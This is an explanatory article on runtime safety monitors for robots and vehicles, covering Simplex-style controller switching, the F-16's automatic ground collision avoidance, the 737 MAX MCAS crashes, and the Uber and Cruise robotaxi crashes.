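According to Phan and colleagues, once the primary controller in the original Simplex design proposed a dangerous command, it stayed off until someone switched it back on. This suits a trial of new software, but a delivery drone would have to finish its trip on the slow backup controller after a single mistake.

Automatic hand-back needs a separate threshold. If control returned as soon as the state was back inside the switching threshold, the two controllers could alternate rapidly. Nesti and colleagues use an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the certified region. Their backup controller takes over at 1 and keeps control until the index falls to 0.1. In the example above, the backup would keep control until x fell below 0.158.

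Phan and colleagues use distance to decide when their rover switches controllers. At top speed, the backup controller takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres, and it hands back control once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The gap gives the primary controller at least 0.4 seconds before another override. For other machines, they simulate the primary controller for several steps and return control to it only if no override would follow. This relies on predicting an untrusted component, but a wrong prediction only causes another switch, because the decision module still checks every step.

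The best boundary depends on how much worse the backup controller performs than the main one. A cautious boundary wastes time if the backup controller is slow, but a generous one causes more switching.

### Drone tests with SOTER

In *SOTER*, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) built both kinds of switching into a programming framework for robots and proved that the combination is safe. In every period, the decision module checks whether any possible series of commands could take the robot out of the safe region within two checking periods. Two periods are needed because the next check may be a full period away and the backup controller may need another period before it runs. With checks every 0.05 seconds, the example would require a threshold of 0.319 instead of 0.405. The safety proof, like that of Mitsch and colleagues, holds no matter how the primary controller chooses its commands.

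The test case was a surveillance drone in a city with fixed, known obstacles and no wind. At high speed, the third-party flight controller overshot its turns and could hit obstacles. It took 10 seconds on average to fly a course of four points, while the backup controller alone took 24 seconds and the combined system, which switched between the two, took 14.

Desai and colleagues then simulated 104 hours of flight, covering about 1,505 kilometres. Backup controllers took control 109 times, and the primary controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time. There were 34 crashes, roughly one every three hours. In each crash, the decision module had ordered the switch, but the computer did not run the backup controller in time. The proof depends on the backup controller running at least once per period, which the ordinary operating system in these tests did not ensure. Desai and colleagues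 believe a real-time operating system, which runs programs by fixed deadlines, would prevent such crashes, but they had not yet tried one.

SOTER also protects the route planner and the battery with separate modules. The battery module lands the drone if two more checking periods at the highest possible power use would leave too little charge to land from the drone's maximum height. It returns control to the normal planner only when the charge is above 85%.

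Separate modules can depend on one another. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues describe a rover that returns to its last charging station when its battery runs low. The mission planner's backup controller picks the station and relies on the return trip using no more energy than the outward trip. Only the navigation module's backup controller guarantees this, so when the planner switches to its backup, navigation must switch too. SOTER leaves this kind of coordinated switching to future work.

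### Training the primary controller on its overrides

Neural Simplex, designed by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, uses overrides to improve the primary controller, which is a neural network. While the backup controller drives, the network keeps producing commands, but they aren't sent to the motors. A simulation predicts where each command would have led, and training heavily penalises those that would have taken the robot out of the recoverable region.

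In a simulated field of twelve obstacles, the backup controller took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which provided about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without its backup from 1,000 starting points. With training, the number of runs with a command that called for an override fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The obstacles were the same in training and testing, so the figures mainly show improvement on a familiar field, and even there the network still needed the monitor.

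A robot trained with a safety monitor switched on can come to depend on the monitor if its mistakes are corrected but not recorded in the training data. Phan and colleagues compared two ways of training networks to control a simulated pendulum. When they replaced each unrecoverable command with the backup controller's safe one and trained on the replacement, the resulting networks issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. Networks trained on their own unrecoverable commands, with a penalty attached, issued none.

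### Replacing the verified backup with a verified plan

A verified backup controller can be hard to build, particularly for machines with complicated physics. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) drop the requirement that the backup controller be verified and instead check each of its plans while the machine runs.

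At every step, the backup controller computes a plan that begins with the primary controller's command and ends in a state the machine can hold forever. For a car, the plan might end with pulling over and parking. The decision module simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and sends its first command to the motors. If the plan is unsafe or the simulation takes too long, the machine continues with the last stored plan.

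The machine provably has a safe plan at every step, because it starts with one and can replace it only with another plan that has passed the check. Both controllers can therefore be wrong without making the machine unsafe. But the decision module must be correct, and it now contains a full simulation of the machine instead of a comparison with a threshold.

Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16 aircraft all flying towards the centre of a circle. The backup controller used neural networks from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other, while Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart, against a required 1,500 feet (457 metres). With four, the networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet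 and so disturbed their flight paths less. With fifteen, the closest approach under Black-Box Simplex was 1,500.5 feet. The design can evidently let aircraft come almost as close as the limit permits, so the required distance has to include a margin for errors in the simulation.

Computing time may limit the method. A laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, and the system made a decision every two seconds. The laptop could therefore simulate about 110 seconds of flight between decisions, or roughly 7 seconds for each of fifteen aircraft if it simulated them one after another. With longer plans, the aircraft would have to rely on stored plans more often or carry more processors.

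### Isolating the monitor

The crashes in the SOTER tests show that a correct decision does not help if the computer fails to carry it out. When the monitor shares a processor with the main controller, one fault can also disable both. In 2009, Stanley Bak, Lui Sha and colleagues introduced System-Level Simplex, which moved the monitor and the backup controller to dedicated hardware so that they would keep working if the main processor or its operating system failed.

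In the hypervisor design by Nesti and colleagues, the trusted side of the chip alone controls the motors and the sensors the monitor needs. It sends measurements to the neural network and receives commands through shared memory. In their pendulum experiment, the monitor also checks whether the network's latest command arrived on time, and a late command triggers a switch just as a dangerous state does.

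The pendulum needs a new command every 4 milliseconds. The full exchange with the neural network took up to 3.98 milliseconds, nearly all of that time, while calculating the stability index took less than 0.0004 milliseconds. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability until the backup controller took over and brought it back to balance.

The second test used a wheeled rover in a corridor. Its monitor limits the speed to 1.5 and then 1.0 metres per second as obstacles get closer, then stops the rover until a person lets it continue. When the experimenters threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within the 100-millisecond sensor cycle. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor limited the speed near the walls, and the rover still reached its goal.

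The rover's safety case is weaker than the pendulum's. Nesti and colleagues set the zones by experiment because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor. They also made the side zones small to avoid constant stops in a corridor two metres wide, reasoning that the network never commands more than 1 metre per second. Safety at the sides therefore depended on the untrusted network staying within that limit, which it no longer did under the simulated attack. The trusted side also ran a reduced version of Linux, which is far larger than the small program that Simplex is meant to rely on.

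### Several backup controllers

A single backup controller must handle every situation, which can make its certified region small. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, use several controllers and adapt the region to the path ahead. Their wheeled delivery robot must stay within one metre of its planned path. Before the robot drives, a computer calculates a separate recoverable region for each range of curvature, since a state that is recoverable on a left-hand bend may not be on a right-hand one. As the robot drives, the decision module selects the regions that match the path ahead and keeps only the states common to all of them.

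The robot has two backup controllers. One drives at up to 1.0 metre per second and can recover from more states, while the other drives at up to 1.5 metres per second and usually recovers faster. The primary controller may continue as long as either backup could take over. During a recovery, the slower backup can hand over to the faster one when the state allows it.

Jäger and colleagues first simulated the robot with the equations they had used to calculate the regions, reversing the primary controller's steering for three seconds in each run. The robot stayed within one metre of the path in all 4,000 runs. Having both backup controllers available gave the primary controller slightly more room. The robot was on average 0.44 metres off the path when the decision module switched, compared with 0.41 metres with only the slower backup and 0.39 metres with only the faster one. On the physical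 robot, the decision module took an average of 0.028 milliseconds, and at most 4.13, of each 50-millisecond control period.

### When the model is wrong

The main objection to Simplex is that the recoverable region and the proof hold only for the dynamics and disturbances in the model. Physical tests by Jäger and colleagues strongly support this objection. In simulation, looking one control period ahead was enough to keep the robot within its limit, but the real robot, with wheel slip and motor delays, left the path by several metres.

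| How far ahead the decision module looked | Largest deviation of the physical robot (limit 1 m) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m |

Fairly small errors in the model can matter. Suppose the machine in the earlier example really follows x′ = 2.2x + u, so the model is off by 10%. The recoverable region then ends at 0.455 instead of 0.5. A decision module that checks every 0.05 seconds and switches at 0.405 could let x reach 0.505, from which the backup controller cannot recover. The threshold should have been 0.360.

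Mehmood and colleagues reply that conventional control theory also needs an accurate model. This answers the charge that Black-Box Simplex demands more than the original, but the objection applies to both. A better reply is to include the uncertainty in the model. If the machine in the example may be pushed by an unknown amount up to 0.1, a threshold of 0.355 covers every case. Mehmood and colleagues took about 2 milliseconds to calculate all the positions that seven simulated robots might reach under such disturbances. The guarantee then depends on the assumed limit for the disturbance, which somebody has to justify.

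Another response is to add a margin and test it. Jäger and colleagues did this by making the decision module look further ahead. They then let a neural network drive the robot on an urban track with a lookahead of 0.6 seconds, and in three runs the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. The result is encouraging, but three runs are few, and a lookahead of 0.5 seconds had failed in some earlier tests. The margin also comes from experiment, not from the proof, and Jäger and colleagues want to replace it by including wheel slip, motor delay and acceleration limits when they calculate the regions.

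Nesti and colleagues checked their pendulum's region by sampling its boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%. They found no unrecoverable state inside it, though they note that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee. A ModelPlex check could detect when the system departs from the model during operation. Phan, Grosu and colleagues plan to borrow techniques from L1Simplex, a Simplex variant that handles such departures.

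The measured state can also be wrong. Desai and colleagues assume that the drone's position estimate is accurate within known bounds. The delivery robot estimates the curvature of its path from a series of waypoints. With many waypoints, it can underestimate a sharp bend and switch too late, and with few, it reacts to noise and switches needlessly.

A Simplex proof does not by itself make a physical robot safe, but the design makes safety depend on braking, slip and delay, which engineers can measure on a test track, rather than on a neural network. This advantage is greatest for machines with simple physics. The delivery robot's region involves only two quantities (its distance from the path and its heading error), yet calculating it for one backup controller took about 100 minutes on a laptop. A humanoid has dozens of joint angles and speeds, and its dynamics change every time a foot touches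 the ground.

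## Automatic recovery in the F-16 and automatic trim in the 737 MAX

In an aircraft, as in a drone, any override has to be a manoeuvre. The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over from the pilot when the jet is about to hit the ground. The Boeing 737 MAX airliner's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), as first delivered, pushed the nose down whenever a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In both aircraft, the primary controller was a trained pilot, who was far more capable than the overriding software.

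MCAS was a flight-control function that Boeing added to improve the aircraft's handling. It did not check the pilots' actions or look for an approaching accident, so it was not a safety monitor, and its record can't be used to estimate how often safety monitors fail. But MCAS shows what can happen when a simple function with control over an aircraft acts on a false reading, and a safety monitor can fail in the same way.

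### How the F-16 recovers

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged jet into the ground because they have passed out in a hard turn, lost their sense of which way is up or fixed their attention on a target. *Auto GCAS*, a page from the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Earlier systems only warned the pilot, which could not help one who was unconscious. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) adds that warning systems are prone to false alarms and that pilots do not always respond to them correctly.

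Auto GCAS works in four steps:

1. It uses GPS to locate the jet and looks up the surrounding terrain in a digital database, as the Air Force Research Laboratory explains.
2. It predicts the path the jet would follow in a recovery and compares that path with the terrain.
3. At the last moment when a recovery is still comfortably possible, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 G, or five times the force of gravity.
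4. Once the jet is clear of the ground, it returns control to the pilot.

The pilot can override the recovery at any time. Two arrowheads on the pilot's display move towards each other as the jet gets closer to triggering the recovery, so an alert pilot can anticipate it.

The recoverable region ends where a pull-up would only just clear the ground. For a jet that keeps a constant speed and already has its wings level, the height lost in the pull-up is approximately:

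(v²/g) · ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1))

Here v is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity, γ (gamma) the angle of the dive and n the strength of the pull in G. In a 45-degree dive at 250 metres per second, a 5-G pull-up takes 450 metres of height. Koltai, Ho and colleagues write in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that Auto GCAS acts 1.5 seconds before the crash becomes unavoidable. The jet in this example descends 265 metres in that time, so the recovery has to start at about 715 metres.

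In a 10-degree dive at the same speed, the pull-up takes only 24 metres, and the recovery can wait until the aircraft is 89 metres above the ground. No fixed height suits both dives, because a limit of 715 metres would trigger constantly in low-level flight and one of 89 metres would be far too late for the steep dive. Earlier designs used height above the ground, and Lyons and colleagues describe the change to a time limit as new.

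Real recoveries also begin at different heights. Popular Science reports two cases from 2020 in which F-16 pilots passed out over Nevada. Auto GCAS took over at about 2,600 feet (790 metres) above the ground in one and 4,000 feet (1,220 metres) in the other. The specialist blog Fighter Sweep reports that in an earlier incident with a student pilot, the system acted at 652 knots and the aircraft fully recovered less than 30 seconds after the loss of control.

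### Why the recovery starts so late

The designers of Auto GCAS gave it three rules, in order of priority: do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, do not impede the mission, and avoid a collision. Avoiding a collision is the system's purpose, but it ranks last because pilots switch off any automatic system that constantly interferes, and it then provides no benefit, according to documentation from the FAA VAIL project. F-16 pilots can switch off Auto GCAS, just as the operator of a test robotaxi had disabled its emergency braking before a fatal crash in Tempe.

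The 1.5 seconds came from flight tests. Pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up at the limit of their comfort and then rated their anxiety. The ratings showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Engineers used the results to find the latest moment when pilots would still consider an automatic recovery a nuisance. The time between that moment and the last possible recovery is called the nuisance budget.

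Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted Auto GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms. Pilots told Koltai and colleagues that it never acts sooner than they would. A pilot who is awake and paying attention has normally pulled up by the time it acts, so an activation usually means something is wrong. These were experimental test pilots, though, with a median of two and a half years' experience with the system, and most strongly trusted its engineers. Squadron pilots may have been harder to convince.

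A late recovery also requires a hard pull. At 2 G instead of 5, the jet in the 45-degree dive would need 1,640 metres to level out, and the system would have to take over while the pilot still had plenty of time to act. This is a problem for light civilian aircraft, whose autopilots generally stay below 2 G. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports on 53 test flights of a civilian version. The early results suggest that a gentler pull can be enough if the system can choose between several escape routes. Such a system waits until only one route is left and then takes it, as the FAA VAIL project describes.

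But this leaves little room for error. In an Air Force dissertation, *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*, Suplisson (2015) writes that this small window close to the ground makes the problem challenging. In the 45-degree dive, an extra delay of half a second would use up 88 of the 265 metres in reserve. Pilots could also use up the margin. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who trusts the system too much may fly more aggressively and use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they can go.

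### Saves and gaps

Air Combat Command reports that the Air Force's test programme, which ended in 2010, recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without failure. The system entered service in 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since then, and Lockheed Martin puts the total at 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Both counts are undated. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) says the Air Force is expanding and upgrading the system, but gives no newer total.

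It isn't always clear what counts as a save. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* describes three incidents involving the F-22, a fighter with a different version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin is sure of only one. The dozen recoveries in the F-16 are still strong evidence that the system works, because most of the pilots were in no condition to recover themselves.

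Auto GCAS's failure rate is harder to establish. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, but Lyons and colleagues describe this figure as a design goal based on past accidents. Confirming it would require a count of saves and a matching count of crashes that happened despite the system, and neither organisation gives the second count alongside its total of saves.

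Because the F-16's recovery system relies on a terrain database, it cannot avoid a new tower that is missing from the database, and a large GPS error would make it compare the jet's path with the wrong terrain. It also does not prevent mid-air collisions, the second largest category of F-16 accidents. Lockheed Martin and the government have developed a separate system for those.

### How MCAS worked

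The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the American accident investigator NTSB, explains that the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. MCAS countered this upward push by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

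As first delivered, MCAS activated when the autopilot was off, the flaps were retracted and the reading from either of two angle-of-attack sensors passed a threshold, so one faulty sensor was enough to trigger it. The Indonesian investigators' final report on the first crash lists this reliance on a single sensor among nine contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019).

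Each activation could move the stabiliser for about 10 seconds. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading was still high 5 seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again, with no limit on the total movement. If pilots reversed 7 of the 10 seconds each time, at the same rate of movement, the remaining 3 seconds would add up to 21 after seven rounds, more than two full activations. South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* reports that investigators and Boeing found in a December 2018 simulator test that two unopposed activations made the control column "too heavy" to move.

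### The two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. Soon after take-off, when the crew retracted the flaps, the automatic trim system, MCAS, pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew corrected this, and 5 seconds later MCAS activated again. They extended the flaps, which kept MCAS inactive for almost two minutes, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes MCAS activated more than 20 times. The crew countered every activation, but only partly for the last few.

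A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. The fault caused many symptoms, and a crew could survive it only by working out which one to act on. This crew noticed the stabiliser moving by itself and used two cutout switches to disconnect its motor. When the captain reconnected the motor, the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected it again and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight.

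After the first crash, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, told pilots to use these switches and leave them off. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The left sensor's reading had jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right sensor's. After MCAS had activated twice, the crew apparently used the cutout switches, but by then the aircraft was so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The flight data suggest that the switches were on again about half a minute before impact. The crew made two brief corrections, and 5 seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

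The investigators disagree about parts of this second crash. According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, the Ethiopian final report gives the probable cause as repeated MCAS inputs caused by a false sensor reading. The NTSB agrees that false readings set off MCAS, but says that a bird had most likely knocked off the sensor's vane and that Boeing had sent all operators information about MCAS four months earlier. Neither point does much to excuse the design, because bird strikes are common and one broken vane should not be able to push an airliner's nose down repeatedly.

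### The assumed pilot response

Boeing considered that MCAS might activate by mistake and rated the hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". This rating determined how strict the safety requirements were. Boeing based it on the assumption that pilots would readily notice the stabiliser moving, correct it immediately and follow the standard procedure for a runaway stabiliser if the movement continued. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and, after new simulator trials, left the rating unchanged.

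FAA guidance allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The South China Morning Post reports that the crews actually took about eight seconds. If the stabiliser moves at a steady rate during a 10-second activation, it completes 30% of its movement in three seconds and 80% in eight.

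Boeing's simulator trials made the pilots' task too easy because its engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not simulate the sensor fault behind it. On the real flights, the sensor's false reading also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots' response. In effect, Boeing relied on the pilots as a backup for MCAS without testing them under the conditions in which MCAS was likely to fail.

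### The cost of a false activation

| | Auto GCAS | MCAS as first delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The predicted recovery path comes too close to the terrain | One high angle-of-attack reading, with flaps retracted and autopilot off |
| Action | Rolls level and pulls up at 5 G | Moves the nose down for about 10 seconds |
| End of the action | Control returns to the pilot once the jet is clear of the ground | Can start again 5 seconds after each correction by the pilots |
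| False activation | Its avoidance ranks above preventing a crash | Rated "major", assuming that pilots respond immediately |

The designers of Auto GCAS aimed to avoid false activations and tested for them with pilots in the air. Boeing underestimated both how dangerous a false activation would be and how hard it would be to respond to one. The direction of the manoeuvre also matters, because a needless pull-up usually takes a jet away from the ground, whereas MCAS pushed an airliner towards it shortly after take-off.

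In an aircraft, false activations can cause more deaths than the monitor prevents. Suppose a fleet without a monitor would have 10 ground collisions in a million flight hours, and a monitor prevents 98% of them. If the monitor also activates falsely once every 1,000 hours, and one in a hundred of these activations causes a crash, it prevents 9.8 crashes and causes 10. With one false activation every 100,000 hours, it causes only 0.1. LeClair and colleagues propose a similar comparison for certifying civilian systems. They borrow the risk ratio from the systems that keep airliners apart, which regulators accept despite a small risk that the systems themselves will cause a collision.

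A simple override with great authority can therefore be the most dangerous part of a system. Even though the rule behind MCAS was short and easy to understand, the system failed in both crashes because it responded as designed to a false input.

One remedy is to make the override harder to trigger and to limit how often it can act. According to Air101, the redesign that the FAA described in 2019 makes MCAS compare both sensors and prevents it from operating if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. MCAS can also activate only once unless the problem has been completely resolved. The sensors differed by about 20 degrees on one of the flights that crashed and about 59 degrees on the other, so the new version would have stayed off on both. Comparing two sensors does not reveal which one is wrong, so the only option is to switch off when they disagree. This works for MCAS because pilots can fly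 the aircraft without it. A monitor that has to keep working after a sensor fault needs a third sensor or another way to identify the false reading.

LeClair and colleagues also propose limiting how forcefully an override can act. Their collision-avoidance system would send its commands through an independent autopilot, which moves the controls only at its normal rates, whatever the command. A fault could then cause a wrong manoeuvre but not a violent one, and the pilot could disconnect the system. They acknowledge that a single failure could still become catastrophic without suitable alerts and a timely response from the pilot.

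## Robotaxi crashes in Tempe and San Francisco

When Uber tested self-driving cars in Arizona, it relied on a person in the driver's seat to intervene, much as Boeing relied on pilots to correct a false MCAS activation within seconds. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car had two systems that could brake automatically in an emergency, but Uber had programmed one to wait one second and set the other to switch off. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her along the road.

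### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's recordings. The road was dry and lit, and the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h), just under the speed limit. The woman was crossing from the left at a spot with no crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away.

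| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
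| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; a one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The wait ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

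Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It assumed that an unknown object was stationary and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane like other traffic. As a result, the software did not predict that the woman would walk into the car's path, even though the sensors tracked her for more than five seconds. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for such people and the operators routinely encountered them. The car slowed slightly before the crash, but only because it was approaching a right turn.

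When the software planned to steer around the unknown object, the car was about 28 metres from the point of impact. At 7 metres per second squared, the hardest braking Uber's software allowed, the car needed about 27 metres to stop. This was the last chance to stop before hitting the pedestrian within that limit, and it would have worked only if the brakes had reached full force immediately. Within another 0.3 seconds, the car no longer had room to steer around her.

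### A one-second wait before braking

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

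Uber told investigators that it had introduced the wait because of false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently when there was no danger. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. If the software had falsely detected an emergency on one trip in a hundred, the cars would have made 500 needless emergency stops on this route alone. Such stops can also cause crashes. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, although the NTSB does not say how many of these followed sudden braking.

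The rule had a serious flaw. The wait began only when avoiding the collision required more braking than the software allowed. After the wait, the software braked hard only if the permitted braking had become enough. Because the car had moved closer during the wait, this could happen only if the hazard had eased by itself. If the person was still in the way, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. It never used its maximum braking just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

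In Tempe, the car travelled about 19 of the last 22 metres during the wait. Removing the wait would have helped only a little, because the system also limited how quickly the braking could build up. At that limit, 5 metres per second cubed, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach their permitted maximum. If they had started 1.2 seconds before the crash, the car would have hit the woman at roughly 35 mph instead of 39. With the limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted later, the speed would have been roughly 23 mph. These estimates leave out any delay in the brakes themselves.

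The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking may be technically reasonable in a system still under development, where false alarms are expected. It objected that Uber had combined this delay with a design that did not brake once a crash was unavoidable, and that the company had too few other safeguards.

### Two braking systems on one car

The XC90 came from the factory with its own safety monitor, City Safety, which uses a radar and a camera to detect vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists ahead. It warns the driver, then brakes if the driver does not react. City Safety worked when a person was driving but switched off when Uber's software took control.

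Volvo and Uber gave two reasons why the systems could not run together. First, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own radio waves, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. Second, Volvo had not designed the brake computer to choose between two sets of commands. If Uber's software commanded gentle braking and City Safety commanded an emergency stop, the computer had no rule for which to follow. If it always followed the stronger command, the car would make every false stop that either system ordered.

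Volvo later simulated the crash with City Safety switched on, varying the woman's walking speed and crossing angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began to brake at 1.4 seconds. In 17 of 20 variations the car missed her, because braking gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the top of the range in which City Safety could respond to pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the scene on a closed course with a real XC90 and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

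The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing all of its functions. In some respects, Uber's software was worse at avoiding collisions than the Volvo system it displaced. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had resolved the conflict between the two systems by moving its own radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo when each system's emergency braking takes priority.

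### The operator as the last monitor

With City Safety off and emergency braking suppressed, only the operator could prevent the crash. She looked down about six seconds before impact and did not look up until one second before. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start braking in time.

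Even so, the one-second wait was a poor way to hand over control. In its analysis of the San Francisco crash, which Cruise (2024) published, the engineering consultancy Exponent notes that most drivers respond within 1.5 seconds to an obvious hazard directly ahead. An operator who first noticed the danger when the wait began might not have reacted before it ended. The handover could work reliably only if the operator had already seen the hazard without the car's help.

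Uber also had good reason to expect inattention. Research in aviation and industry has found that people are bad at watching for rare failures and get worse as the automation improves. This operator had driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber occasionally reviewed footage from the cameras facing its operators, and in less than a year it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Despite this, about five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The NTSB listed inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

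### Braking without the wait

Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor ordered the state to suspend its permission to test there. It resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018 with several changes:

- City Safety stays on while Uber's software drives.
- The software brakes without waiting, even if it can only reduce the force of the impact.
- It keeps an object's earlier positions when the classification changes, and allows for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.
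- Each car carries two people, and a camera system sounds a chime if the one in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.
- The top speed is 25 mph instead of 45, on a loop one mile long.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the wait. The lower speed probably helped. At 7 metres per second squared, a car needs 29 metres to stop from 45 mph but only 9 metres from 25 mph, so the software can observe an object for longer before it has to brake. The cars might still have needed the wait at 45 mph. But Uber had ways to deal with false activations without weakening the monitor, although slower cars would have collected test data more slowly. The designers of Auto GCAS faced the same pressure from pilots and built their system around avoiding false activations.

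The NTSB also recommended that the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, require developers to submit safety assessments, which had been voluntary, before testing on public roads. It asked Arizona to set up an application process in which experts would review a company's plans for preventing crashes and keeping operators attentive.

### A stop and a restart in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a woman crossed a street in San Francisco against the signal. She walked through the lane of a Cruise car with no operator inside and stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her there and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in the reports Cruise commissioned.

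| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car stops tracking her continuously |
| −0.78 | She enters its lane 6.6 metres ahead; the car is doing 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
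| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 | Its left front wheel spins |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged her for about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

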